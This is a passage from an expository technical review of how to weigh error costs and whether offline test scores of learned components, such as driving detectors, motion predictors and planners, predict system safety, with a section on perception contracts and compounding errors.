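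The people harmed by errors may not be asked how to weigh them. Berk and colleagues describe asking only officials. Geoffrey Barnes, who helped to build Philadelphia's later tool, told the National Institute of Justice that an agency's leaders must choose the balance between errors because they have to live with the consequences. This is a good reason not to leave the choice to statisticians, but people on probation and victims of crime live with the consequences more directly. These two groups also overlap, since the department's clients made up more than 22% of those arrested for murder in Philadelphia in 2006 and 16% of the victims.

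Asking a wider public doesn't fully solve this problem. Wernick and colleagues suggest that their respondents may have accepted so many false alarms because they expected them to happen to other people. At the rate they accepted for air travel, officials in the European Union would have to check about 140,000 passengers a day. Finns also have unusually high trust in their police, and only 2% of the respondents said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland. People who expect the police to stop them might give a different answer, but a representative survey includes few of them.

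### When a range is enough

Engineers often don't need an exact ratio, which makes all these difficulties less serious. The statisticians Niall Adams and David Hand argued in 1999 that people who can't state an exact ratio can usually give a range of plausible values. Engineers can then check whether the best decision is the same throughout the range.

In the cancer study, the ten people's thresholds ranged from about 0.03 to 0.36. Under all ten, a patient with a 50% probability of cancer would count as high risk and one with a 1% probability wouldn't. At 10%, two people's weights would put the patient in the high-risk group and the other eight people's wouldn't. The disagreement matters only for patients whose probabilities fall between the lowest and highest thresholds, so an exact ratio matters less if the model gives most patients a probability near 0 or 1.

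Engineers can also compare whole classifiers with a cost curve, which plots each one's expected cost against the relative cost of its errors. Like a decision curve, it lets readers with different priorities use the same graph. In the Philadelphia test, if a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs r, the forecasts' errors cost a total of 2,193 + 198r, and flagging nobody costs 345r.

| Cost of a miss, r | Total cost of the forecasts | Total cost of flagging nobody |
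|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3,579 | 2,415 |
| 12 | 4,569 | 4,140 |
| 15 | 5,163 | 5,175 |
| 20 | 6,153 | 6,900 |

The lines cross at a ratio of about 14.9. If the officials had been sure that the ratio was between 7 and 12, they could have rejected these forecasts without agreeing on an exact number, assuming the charges were an accurate record of who had offended. If they had said only that it was between 10 and 20, they would have had to narrow the range or collect more evidence, for instance on whether closer supervision prevents murders.

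Ranges can also help with a planner, although it needs more numbers. In the earlier example of a cone on the road, hitting the cone had a penalty of 10 and braking hard had a penalty of 5. Suppose engineers can say only that the first penalty is between 8 and 20 and the second between 3 and 7. If the cone is certainly in the car's path, braking is always better, because the lowest penalty for a collision (8) is above the highest for braking (7). If there is a 50% chance that the cone is in the path, driving on has an expected penalty of between 4 and 10. This overlaps the range for braking, so the better choice depends on the exact penalties.

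The car may then have a third option, such as slowing down gently until its sensors get a better view. If slowing down has a penalty of at most 1 and leaves enough time to brake gently if the cone turns out to be in the path, the car can slow down without anyone deciding exactly how bad a collision would be.

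## Whether a component's test scores predict how the system behaves

The fastest way to test a learned component, such as a self-driving car's object detector, is to score it offline on recorded data. In an offline test, the next image is the one already recorded, whatever the model predicts. In a closed-loop test, the car acts on the model's output, so a wrong turn changes the images the camera records next. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) needed about four minutes to compute a detector's offline scores and three days to test it by driving in a simulator. Engineers could skip much of that driving if the offline scores predicted its results.

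Most studies of this question report a correlation, which is 0 if two measures have no consistent relationship and 1 or −1 if one predicts the other perfectly. The correlations range from very weak to above 0.9. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies compared different kinds of models, on different data, with different measures of driving.

### Steering errors and crashes

An early study, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018), trained 45 neural networks to steer a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The networks differed in size, training data and loss function. Each predicted a steering angle from a camera image, and the basic offline score was the average squared difference between that angle and the one an automated expert driver had chosen. The closed-loop score was the share of 25 trips the car completed. The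 main comparison used a town and weather that were new to the networks and left out the half of the results with the worst offline scores.

| Offline test | Correlation with trips completed |
|---|---|
| Squared error, forward camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error, forward camera, with disturbances to the expert's steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error, three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error, forward camera | 0.61 |
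| Share of images with the wrong direction (left, straight or right), forward camera | 0.65 |

The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one measure accounted for by a straight-line relationship with the other. That share was about 15% in the basic setup and about 59% with three cameras. The two added cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resembled the view from a car that has drifted off course. An expert rarely drifts, so images from the forward camera alone hardly test whether a network can recover from its own mistakes.

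Codevilla and colleagues also compared two networks with similar prediction errors. One completed most of its trips, but the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The second network had made a large but brief steering error in a turn, which hardly affected its average error over hours of driving.

Since mistakes matter more at high speed, they also tried multiplying each steering error by the car's speed. This didn't improve the correlation, possibly because the expert slowed down for turns, so errors made on turns, where the bad network crashed, counted for less. Accounting for one part of the context, such as speed, can make a score worse if it reduces the weight given to another, such as turns.

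Engineers often only need to pick the best of a few models. In 12 such choices, the network with the lowest squared error was the best driver six times. A score that counted how often the steering angle differed from the expert's by at least 10% identified the best driver ten times.

### Sixteen detectors in one car

Those networks turned images directly into steering, whereas Schreier and colleagues tested a separate component, the object detector, and kept the rest of the driving system the same. They trained eight types of detector, saved each one halfway through training and again at the end, and put all 16 versions into a simulated car. The car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km each in heavy traffic. Its driving score was the share of the route it completed, reduced for collisions and traffic violations.

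| Offline score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average displacement of the planner's path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Displacement of the end of the planner's path | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The correlations are absolute values, since a better detector should lead to fewer collisions. They are much higher than the 0.39 for steering error, and the experiment's design partly explains why. Including half-trained detectors widened the range of quality, which makes it easier for any reasonable score to rank models correctly. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared PKL with average precision, as the two agreed much less among the best detectors. Codevilla and colleagues had narrowed the range by leaving out the worst half of their models.

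Schreier and colleagues also computed the offline scores from recordings of the same drives that produced the driving scores. If a detector missed a car and the simulated vehicle hit it, the miss affected both scores. A score from a fixed set of recordings, which is what engineers usually have, might predict driving performance less accurately.

The two displacement measures, which give the distance between the path the planner chooses with the detected objects and the one it chooses with the correct objects, did worse than the ordinary detection scores. Schreier and colleagues concluded that nobody should rely on planner-based scores alone. But they didn't test PKL or the other published planner-aware metrics. Li and Yang's objection that the size of a change in path doesn't show how dangerous it is also applies to displacement in metres. So the result is better evidence against measuring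 displacement than against using the planner.

The ranking of the scores is also uncertain. With 16 independent detectors, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.62 to 0.95 for a measured correlation of 0.85, and about 0.47 to 0.92 for a correlation of 0.78. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the detectors came in pairs of the same type.

The most predictive metric also depended on the outcome being predicted. When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, the metric's correlation with collisions rose to 0.96, but its correlation with the driving score fell. A car that is cautious around nearby objects may hit fewer of them but complete less of its route.

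### The same predictions with a different planner

Schreier and colleagues used only one planner and warned that another might respond to different features of the detections. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) paired two planners with several motion predictors, which estimate where other road users will go. They ran each pair in 50 simulated scenes that required interaction, such as merging or letting a pedestrian cross.

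The simpler planner uses only the most probable path for each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepares for several possible paths and delays committing to one. The driving score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, progress and comfort. A scene scores 0 if the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area.

| Predictor | Offline error | Score with simpler planner | Score with contingency planner |
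|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Autobot | 0.60 m | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Simple rules of motion | 2.23 to 3.89 m | 0.697 | 0.748 |
| Perfect predictions | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |

The offline error is the average distance between the true path and the closest of the predicted paths. With the simpler planner, prediction rules that ignore the road and other traffic did as well as the best learned predictors, even though their offline error was several times as large, but with the contingency planner they did worst. An engineer who knew only the offline errors couldn't have foreseen both results.

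Autobot had the same offline error as MTR but did much worse with the simpler planner. Its predictions changed about twice as much from one moment to the next, and Bouzidi and colleagues think this forced the planner to keep changing its plan. The offline test used one prediction per scene, so it couldn't detect this instability.

Changing the planner also raised the score more than perfecting the predictions did. For a car with MTR and the simpler planner, perfect predictions raised the score from 0.697 to 0.746, while switching to the contingency planner raised it to 0.818. Even with perfect predictions, the simpler planner caused collisions in 12% of the scenes.

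MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and did worse by 4 centimetres in the offline test. With the contingency planner, however, it had a higher score than MTR, and the car collided in one of 50 scenes instead of four. The difference is too small to show that the car drives better with the smaller model, but it gives no sign that MTR's advantage in the offline test made the car safer.

### Within one family and across many

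Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, got a more encouraging result by changing only the scale of its models. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the models ranged from under 1 million to 118 million parameters. They shared the same basic design and loss function and learned from about 447,000 hours of human driving. As training compute grew, both the offline loss and the number of failures in simulated driving fell.

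A 30-second simulated trip counted as a failure if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Before comparing the models, the researchers adjusted them to be about equally assertive. Otherwise, a cautious model and a bold one might have had different failure counts for reasons unrelated to their offline loss.

Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies found weaker links between test scores and system behavior because they compared models that differed in design, size and training objective. This is plausible because changing only the scale may improve models in many respects at once, including some that the offline loss doesn't measure. Models of different designs, however, can have the same loss but differ in assertiveness or in the stability of their predictions.

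However, the definition of failure probably strengthened the link. A model lowers its training loss by predicting what people do, and two of the three kinds of failure are departures from what a person did. An overly slow trip also counts the same as a collision, so the failure count shows that scale brought the models closer to human driving, but not how much less harm they would do.

Comparisons across designs still produce conflicting results, depending on which offline score is used. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for complete driving models instead of running their own tests. They used rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models. For seven methods, the correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving score was −0.36. The correlation should be negative if models with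 lower error drive better, but this one is weak. The seven pairs of numbers in their table give an even weaker correlation of about −0.14. With so few methods, neither figure rules out a real relationship.

Across eight methods, the rank correlation between a safety-aware offline score and the driving score was 0.90. The offline score is based on comparing a planned four-second path with recorded traffic. A path that causes a collision or leaves the road loses most or all of its score, and other paths are graded on progress, comfort and time to a possible collision. The score therefore depends on what would happen if the car followed the path, rather than on how closely the path matches a human driver's.

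The figures 0.90 and −0.36 can't be compared directly, because they come from different sets of methods and use different rules for the driving score. Only three methods appear in both sets. The safety-aware score ranks those three in the same order as the driving score, and displacement error ranks them in the reverse order. This agrees with the main result, but three methods are very little evidence.

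Of the eight methods, SafeDrive had the best results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but only the fifth-best driving score. Wang and colleagues blame penalties for driving too slowly. But by their own description, this comparison reports slow driving separately, so the penalties shouldn't have lowered SafeDrive's driving score. Chance may have played a part, since the same model's score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

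Of the parts of the safety-aware score, progress had the highest correlation with driving (0.83) and collision avoidance the lowest (0.45). All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 for avoiding collisions. With so little variation in those scores, the low correlation doesn't mean that collisions matter less than progress.

The driving score also includes judgments about how severe each infraction is. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies a trip's score by 0.5, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. Running two red lights therefore multiplies the score by 0.49, a slightly larger penalty than for hitting one pedestrian, whatever the speed of the impact. An offline score that perfectly predicted the driving score would reproduce these judgments.

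### When better detection leads to a worse decision

All these studies compare whole models, so they can't show which errors changed the driving. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, examined individual decisions instead. They ran the same detector on each recorded image at low and at high resolution, passed both outputs to the same controller, and compared the two decisions. In the notation of the formula for harm, the value of the higher resolution is

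L(π(ŷ_low), s) − L(π(ŷ_high), s),

where L is a loss on the decision, given the true scene s. The value is positive if the higher resolution led to a better decision and negative if it led to a worse one.

Their main example is a braking controller that works in four steps.

1. It estimates from the image where each detected object is on the road.
2. It keeps only the objects in a corridor 2.4 metres wide in front of the car.
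3. It calculates the braking needed to stop 2 metres behind the most urgent object.
4. It keeps the car's speed if the result is below 1 m/s², brakes at 2.5 m/s² if it is between 1 and 3.5, and brakes at 6 m/s² if it is higher.

The loss compares this command with the braking that the objects' true positions require. If the braking is too weak, the loss is the square of the shortfall, plus an extra penalty for very large shortfalls. If it is too hard, the loss is 0.12 times the square of the excess. Changing the command adds a small penalty.

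In two of the images, the detector misses a bus at low resolution and finds it at high resolution. In one, the bus is in the car's path and the controller correctly slows down. In the other, the bus is outside the path, but the controller wrongly places it inside and brakes hard. At low resolution, the car would correctly have kept its speed. The penalty is 0.12 × 6² = 4.32 for the braking and 0.02 × 6 = 0.12 for the change of command, so the better detection has a value of −4.44.

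A score that counts missed objects would improve by the same amount in both images. In the second image, the detector correctly found the bus at higher resolution, but the estimate of the bus's position was wrong. At low resolution, the detector missed the bus, so the position error had no effect and the system made the right decision.

Such cases are a small share of all frames but a large share of those in which resolution affected the loss. Under this controller, the higher resolution changed the loss in only 273 of 3,376 frames, or about 8%, improving the decision in 165 and worsening it in 108. The benefits were larger than the harms, so using high resolution everywhere lowered the total loss by 16.5%. Using it only where it helped would have lowered the loss by 27.8%.

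Cong and Luong repeated the test with other recordings and other downstream systems. KITTI and nuPlan are two more public collections of driving data.

| Recordings and downstream system | Frames where the loss changed | Share of these made worse | Reduction in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, 85 scenes, braking | 273 of 3,376 | 40% | 16.5% |
| nuScenes, all 850 scenes, braking | 2,893 of 34,149 | 47% | 1.1% |
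| KITTI, braking | 2,075 of 8,008 | 34% | 51.7% |
| KITTI, braking and moving sideways | 678 of 8,008 | 48% | 12.8% |
| nuPlan, PDM-Closed planner | 45 of 1,440 | 44% | 9.8% |
| nuPlan, IDM planner | 5 of 1,440 | 40% | 1.4% |

In every setting where the system had to estimate positions from the image or work with real detections, between 34% and 62% of the changes that mattered made the decision worse. The 62% figure came from the PDM-Closed planner on another set of recordings.

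Replacing a detector with one that is about equally good but makes different mistakes should worsen roughly half of the affected decisions, which is the baseline for these percentages. Cong and Luong found that 45.5% and 52.4% of affected decisions got worse in two such replacements, and between 40.7% and 44.2% in three clear upgrades. Even an upgrade that helps overall thus makes many decisions worse. The share of worse decisions also doesn't measure how much worse they are. On KITTI, a third of the affected braking decisions got worse, yet the total loss fell by half.

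At higher resolution, a detector finds more real objects but also reports more objects that aren't there. In a version of the nuScenes test that gave correctly detected objects their true positions, 76% of the harmed frames contained a new false detection that the controller reacted to, compared with 29% of the improved frames.

With true positions instead of estimated ones, the KITTI controller that can also move the car sideways benefited much more from the higher resolution. The share of affected decisions that got worse fell from 48% to 3%, and the reduction in total loss rose from 12.8% to 68.3%. The detector and its detections were the same in both cases, so no test of the detector alone would have shown this difference. The simple braking controller gained less from true positions, and 25% of its affected decisions still got worse.

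### One change that helps one system and hurts another

The same change in detections can also have opposite effects on two downstream systems. On nuScenes, Cong and Luong compared the braking controller with the learned planner that PKL uses, again with true positions for correctly detected objects. The higher resolution changed the loss of both systems in 79 frames. In 40 of these, it lowered one system's loss and raised the other's.

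In those 40 frames, any score that ignores the downstream system is wrong for at least one of the two. But the planner's loss measures distance from the path a human driver took, not danger, so some of the disagreement may come from the different losses rather than different risks.

Cong and Luong also tested PKL and Li and Yang's score, which Schreier and colleagues had not done. They used each score to pick the 20% of frames where high resolution seemed most valuable, then calculated how much of the best possible reduction in loss this choice achieved.

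| Score used to pick frames | Braking controller | Learned planner, compared with the human's path | Learned planner, compared with its own plan for the correct objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| Fewer missed objects | 17% | 23% | 33% |
| Detection errors weighted by risk | 58% | 18% | 46% |
| PKL | 24% | 36% | 87% |
| Li and Yang's score | 17% | 38% | 85% |

PKL does very well in the last column, largely because it is designed to measure how far errors move that planner's output. Its result falls to 36% when the standard is the path a person took. For the braking controller it falls to 24%, with a confidence interval from 1% to 43%, so it may be no better than chance. This supports the view that a planner-aware score is valid only for its own planner. It also shows that agreement with a planner's ideal output is not the same as good driving.

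The risk-weighted score was best for the braking controller, but only when it used the true positions. With positions estimated from the image, it achieved 23%, compared with 29% for PKL.

A real car wouldn't brake for an object that appears in a single image, so Cong and Luong repeated the KITTI tests with a rule that ignored any object not detected in three images in a row. The share of worse decisions changed by at most 6.8 percentage points. They also varied the loss weights and the corridor width, and the share stayed between 33% and 55% with estimated positions.

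A more serious limitation is that the study compares two commands at a single moment, with the scene and the car's earlier actions held fixed. One needless hard braking may have no consequences if the car corrects it at the next image, or it may cause a collision. To check the link with driving, Cong and Luong simulated what followed 70 decisions that changed the PDM-Closed planner's safety over the next eight seconds. The effect on the single decision and the effect on the drive had the same direction in 57% of cases, with a confidence interval of 41% to 73%, so the value of a single decision may predict the outcome no better than chance.

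### Average performance, rare crashes and real roads

An average can also depend on a handful of scenes. When Cong and Luong extended the braking test from 85 nuScenes scenes to all 850, the reduction in loss from high resolution fell from 16.5% to 1.1%, with a confidence interval from a 17% reduction to an 18% increase. The eight most influential scenes were all at night, and seven came from only two recordings. Without the scene where high resolution did the most harm, the reduction was 9.1%. Without the scene where it helped most, high resolution increased the loss by 2.2%. More than 34,000 frames were too few to tell whether high resolution helped on average, because the errors that mattered most were rare and occurred together.

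Driving scores can improve while a weakness in dangerous situations remains. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that driving models trained on more data drove better in simulation, with fewer collisions and more progress towards their goals. The researchers then used a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the models' internal activity where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. In near-collisions, the models often registered the critical vehicle too late. A linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, but another test also suggested that the models' driving was fragile. The models drove worse when the researchers removed random vehicles from the scene, which should have made driving easier.

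The closed-loop results all come from simulators, which leave out some difficulties of real roads. In Schreier and colleagues' tests, the simulator gave the car correct lane and traffic-light information. In Bouzidi and colleagues' scenes, other road users repeated their recorded movements without reacting to the car. Codevilla and colleagues expected steering error to be only weakly related to driving performance on real roads too, but they were less sure of the exact correlations and called for a similar study with physical vehicles.

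Simulated tests are also short compared with the distance driven between serious accidents. Each of the 16 detectors in Schreier and colleagues' experiment drove about 54 km in total. Collisions were frequent in the simulator's dense traffic, so this was enough to separate good detectors from poor ones. But a flaw that caused one fatal crash every 100,000 km would have had about a 1 in 1,850 chance of causing one during a detector's test.

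## Whether a system requirement can be divided into component requirements

Offline scores measure a component's errors without regard to how much error the system can tolerate. If engineers could first work out that tolerance, turning "the car must not hit anything" into a limit on the detector's errors, a test of the detector alone would again be evidence about safety. Such a limit is a component contract. As long as the component's errors stay within it, the system should have the required property.

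Many safety arguments don't show how a component's performance supports the system's safety requirement. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) quote two sample claims from an earlier template for such arguments. One is that an automated vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles. The other is that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't explain how the second claim supports the first.

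### A limit on the detector's error in braking

Suppose a planner brakes fully as soon as the reported distance to a stationary obstacle falls to d. If the detector overestimates the distance by e, the obstacle is only d − e away when the planner reacts. The car stops in time if this is at least its stopping distance, so the contract is

e ≤ d − (vt + v²/(2a)).

With the same reaction time as before (0.5 seconds), the limits are as follows.

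| Speed | Planner brakes at | Braking | Largest safe overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 40 m | 7 m/s² | 19.3 m |
| 50 km/h | 22 m | 7 m/s² | 1.3 m |
| 30 km/h | 22 m | 7 m/s² | 12.9 m |
| 50 km/h | 22 m | 5 m/s² | None: the car can't stop in time |

No single average error expresses this limit. Suppose the planner brakes at 40 metres on open roads and at 22 metres in dense traffic, and the car always travels at 50 km/h. With a detector that overestimates every distance by 2 metres, the car hits obstacles in dense traffic at about 11 km/h. With a detector that overestimates by 10 metres on open roads and by 1 metre in dense traffic, the car always stops in time, even though the average error is 5.5 metres if the two situations are equally common. Underestimates make the car brake too early, so they need a separate limit.

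In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) note that a simple range of acceptable error may not be enough to express a safety limit. They also show that an accurate output can be dangerous. After roadworks move a lane, a lane-keeping system may correctly measure the distance to the old markings and steer the car out of the new lane. A contract that limited only the error in distance would accept this output.

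The detector also has to share the margin with other components. At 50 km/h, every extra tenth of a second of software delay uses up 1.4 metres. Engineers could divide the 19.3 metres by allowing the detector an error of 10 metres and the software an extra delay of 0.6 seconds, or by allowing 5 metres and 1 second. Either division is safe. But if one supplier builds a detector to the 10-metre allowance and another writes software to the 1-second allowance, the two can use up 23.9 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 29 km/h. The system requirement doesn't determine which division to use, so somebody has to choose one for all the suppliers.

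### What researchers have proved for learned perception

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines a contract for learned perception as a rule that assigns a set of permitted outputs to each true state of the system. The contract must meet two conditions. Conformance means that the perception software's output is always in the permitted set, in every state and environment that the contract covers. Correctness means that the system stays safe whichever permitted output the controller receives. Engineers can often prove correctness, because it concerns the controller and the machinery. Researchers have mostly had to estimate conformance from samples, because it concerns a large neural network's response to every possible image.

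Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) gave an early guarantee in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, for machines that move according to known linear equations and use a learned model to estimate their position from images. They assumed that the model's error changes gradually as the machine moves away from the states in the model's training data. If the error is 0.1 metres at a training state and grows by at most 0.2 metres for each metre of distance, it is at most 0.2 metres half a metre away. A controller that tolerates errors of this size can keep the machine near the training states, where the errors stay small. They proved that this works indefinitely under certain conditions, and illustrated the method on an artificial example and in the CARLA simulator.

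Their proof needs a limit on the error at every state the machine may reach, but a generalization bound limits only the average error. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) shows that robustness requires limits at every point, and that the number of training examples needed to get them grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid with ten values per dimension has 100 points in two dimensions and a million in six. *VISION-SLS* (2026) says that model-based methods with guarantees are still limited mainly to linear systems with few dimensions, or depend on designing estimation and control separately.

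Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, started from the system requirement instead. Their main example was a simulated electric vehicle that used a neural network to find its lane. They required that a combined measure of the vehicle's distance from the lane centre and its heading error never increase. They divided the vehicle's possible positions and headings into as many as 160 cells. For each cell, they estimated the network's typical output and calculated how far an output could depart from it before the controller broke the requirement. A program-checking tool then confirmed that the controller's code met the requirement for every output within these limits.

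Near the centre of the lane, the limits were almost zero or didn't exist, although the vehicle is safest there. When the vehicle is perfectly positioned, almost any perception error makes its position slightly worse and so violates the requirement. Hsieh and colleagues then required only that the combined measure stay below a fixed value, and the problem at the centre disappeared. An unnecessarily strict system requirement can therefore produce a component requirement that no detector can meet.

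With the finest division, more than 90% of the network's outputs were within the limits in several cells. But the controller acts ten times a second, so even at 90%, about one output a second could be outside the limits. Such an output doesn't necessarily cause an accident, but the proof no longer applies. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating the percentage as the probability that the system is safe, because they sampled positions and lighting evenly, and a real vehicle won't encounter them evenly.

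Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, searched for the environments in which a contract holds. They simulated an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. If their algorithm couldn't prove the requirement for the whole range of lighting or fog, it removed conditions in which perception was poor and tried again. They then simulated flights inside and outside the remaining conditions.

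| System | Outputs within the contract | Safe runs inside the conditions | Safe runs outside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing aircraft | 92.4% | 30 of 30 | 2 of 10 |
| Racing drone | 72.4% | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The contracts clearly separated good conditions from bad ones, some of which were hard to guess. Low sun could spoil a landing in otherwise good light because glare hid the runway, but it helped in dim light. The runs are much weaker evidence of safety. Thirty safe landings are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, and the proof assumes full conformance, which neither system had.

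More recent work has extended the proofs. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, derived contracts under which an aircraft converges to its planned landing path, with a target error of less than 3.6 metres. They used simulated images as well as Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with different amounts of light and snow. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the perception software with a simpler model and bounds everything the system could do with that model's outputs. The result applies to the real system only if the simpler model covers what the real software does, so conformance is still the weak point of these proofs.

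### From a crash rate to an error rate

A contract that covers every state may be too strict for a car in traffic, because no detector is perfect. Salay and colleagues propose a template that uses rates instead.

1. Engineers set a limit on how often misperception may cause a crash.
2. They divide this limit among hazards. For each one, they describe a driving scenario and the sequences of misperceptions that would make the car act dangerously in it. A car waiting to turn left, for example, might miss an oncoming vehicle in several images and pull out.
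3. They estimate how often the scenario occurs and how often such a sequence would lead to a crash, which gives a limit on how often the sequence may occur.
4. They divide that limit among conditions that affect only perception, such as glare.
5. They turn the results into limits on error rates in single images, which they can test.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers allow one such left-turn crash per 10 million kilometres. If the car turns left in front of oncoming traffic once every 10 kilometres, it makes a million such turns over that distance. If one dangerous sequence in ten ends in a crash, the detector can be allowed to produce at most ten such sequences in those million turns, or one per 100,000 turns.

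The template assumes that all the other components work as designed. Engineers can relax this assumption, for instance by adding a failure rate for the camera, but the detector's limit then depends on that rate. The last step also requires engineers to know how errors in successive images are related.

### Errors that occur together

Suppose the car pulls out only if the detector misses the oncoming vehicle in ten images in a row. At the 1% miss rate of the earlier pedestrian example, the probability of ten misses in a row is 10⁻²⁰ if the misses are independent and 1% if they always occur together. To keep this probability below one in 100,000, engineers could accept a miss rate of about 32% per image in the first case but only 0.001% in the second. The same system requirement leads to component requirements that differ by a factor of more than 30,000.

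Real detectors are somewhere in between, and a rare but lasting cause of misses can account for most of the risk. Suppose the misses are independent except in one turn in 10,000, when low sun hides the oncoming vehicle for the whole turn. The miss rate per image rises only from 1% to 1.01%, so a test that counted missed images would show almost no change. But the probability of ten misses in a row rises to about one in 10,000, which is ten times the limit.

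Engineers can avoid assuming that the detector's misses are independent by testing whole sequences of images. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses ten images in a row in fewer than one turn in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 representative turns in which this never happened, and taking more images of the same turns wouldn't reduce that number.

Dependence between errors also matters when engineers divide a requirement between two sensors. If a camera and a radar each miss 1% of obstacles and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.01% of obstacles. That figure rises to 1% if they miss exactly the same obstacles, because the second sensor then detects nothing that the first one misses.

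### Errors that lead to further errors

Even if a model's errors are independent at first, one mistake can put the system in a situation where the next is more likely. A car that steers badly may end up in a position that its training data don't cover. Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), for a model that learns to copy an expert's actions. Let ε be the probability that the model chooses a wrong action in the situations the expert encounters. If a task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, the model's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

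T²ε.

At each of the T steps, the model has at most an ε chance of making its first mistake. After that mistake, it may do badly at every remaining step, which adds at most T to its total loss.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100, which is useless because the total cost over 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway. The actual cost can still be large, however. If the model can never recover from its first mistake and incurs a cost of 1 at that step and every later one, its expected total cost is about 37, although it errs in only 1% of the expert's situations.

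Ross, Gordon and Bagnell gave a better bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011),

uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if an expert then takes over. The model makes an average of Tε mistakes, and each adds at most u. If u is 2, the bound is 2 instead of 100. Here ε is the error rate in situations that the model itself gets into. To make that rate small, the researchers let the model act, asked the expert what to do in each situation it reached, and trained it again on the answers.

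A test of the model can measure ε, but u is a property of the system. On a wide road, an expert may be able to correct a bad steering command within two steps. Beside a cliff, it may be impossible to correct, so u could be as high as 100 and the bound would return to 100. Similarly, in the braking example, missing an obstacle in one image at 50 km/h and ten images a second delays braking by 1.4 metres. This does no harm if the margin is 19.3 metres but is just enough to cause a collision if the margin is 1.3 metres.

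These bounds treat each action as right or wrong. That doesn't suit steering, because a model almost never chooses exactly the same angle as an expert, so researchers measure the size of the difference instead. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small differences can lead to errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even if the expert acts smoothly and predictably and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves. A 1-millimetre deviation that grew by 10% per step would reach almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

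The result applies to models that learn only from an expert's recordings and choose each action as a smooth, fixed function of the current state. More complex models, such as those that plan several actions at once, and models trained on recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations can avoid compounding errors. A perception contract avoids them in another way, because its proof covers every state the system can reach while the errors stay within their limits. This requires more than a low average error on recordings.

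### When the surrounding system changes

A contract can stop holding even if nobody alters the component. The Ariane 5 rocket reused navigation software from its predecessor, Ariane 4. On Ariane 5's first flight, on 4 June 1996, the software tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could hold values only up to 32,767. The number was too large, and the navigation unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swivelled the engines sharply. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

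The official inquiry, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that engineers had deliberately left this conversion unprotected. They had protected four of seven similar conversions and reasoned that the other three values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast. The calculation also served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The software contained no learned component and the limit was precise, but the limit depended on Ariane 4's flight path.

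A detector's contract depends on its surroundings in the same way. If a carmaker raises a car's top speed from 30 to 50 km/h and the planner still brakes at 22 metres, the permitted overestimate of distance falls from 12.9 to 1.3 metres. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues assume a fixed system for this reason in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), a paper from the supplier Bosch. They note that adding a type of sensor, or changing how the car combines its sensors, would change a component's task or its relevance.

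Defenders of contracts can reply that engineers should derive them again after each change. Calculating the limits can be quick. Hsieh and colleagues did it for all the cells in their lane-keeping example in 5 to 23 minutes. If only the controller has changed, engineers can keep the detector and compare its existing test results with the new limits. This is a strong advantage over training a detector for one planner, since that detector may need retraining for the next. But if the new limits are tighter, the old detector may not meet them.

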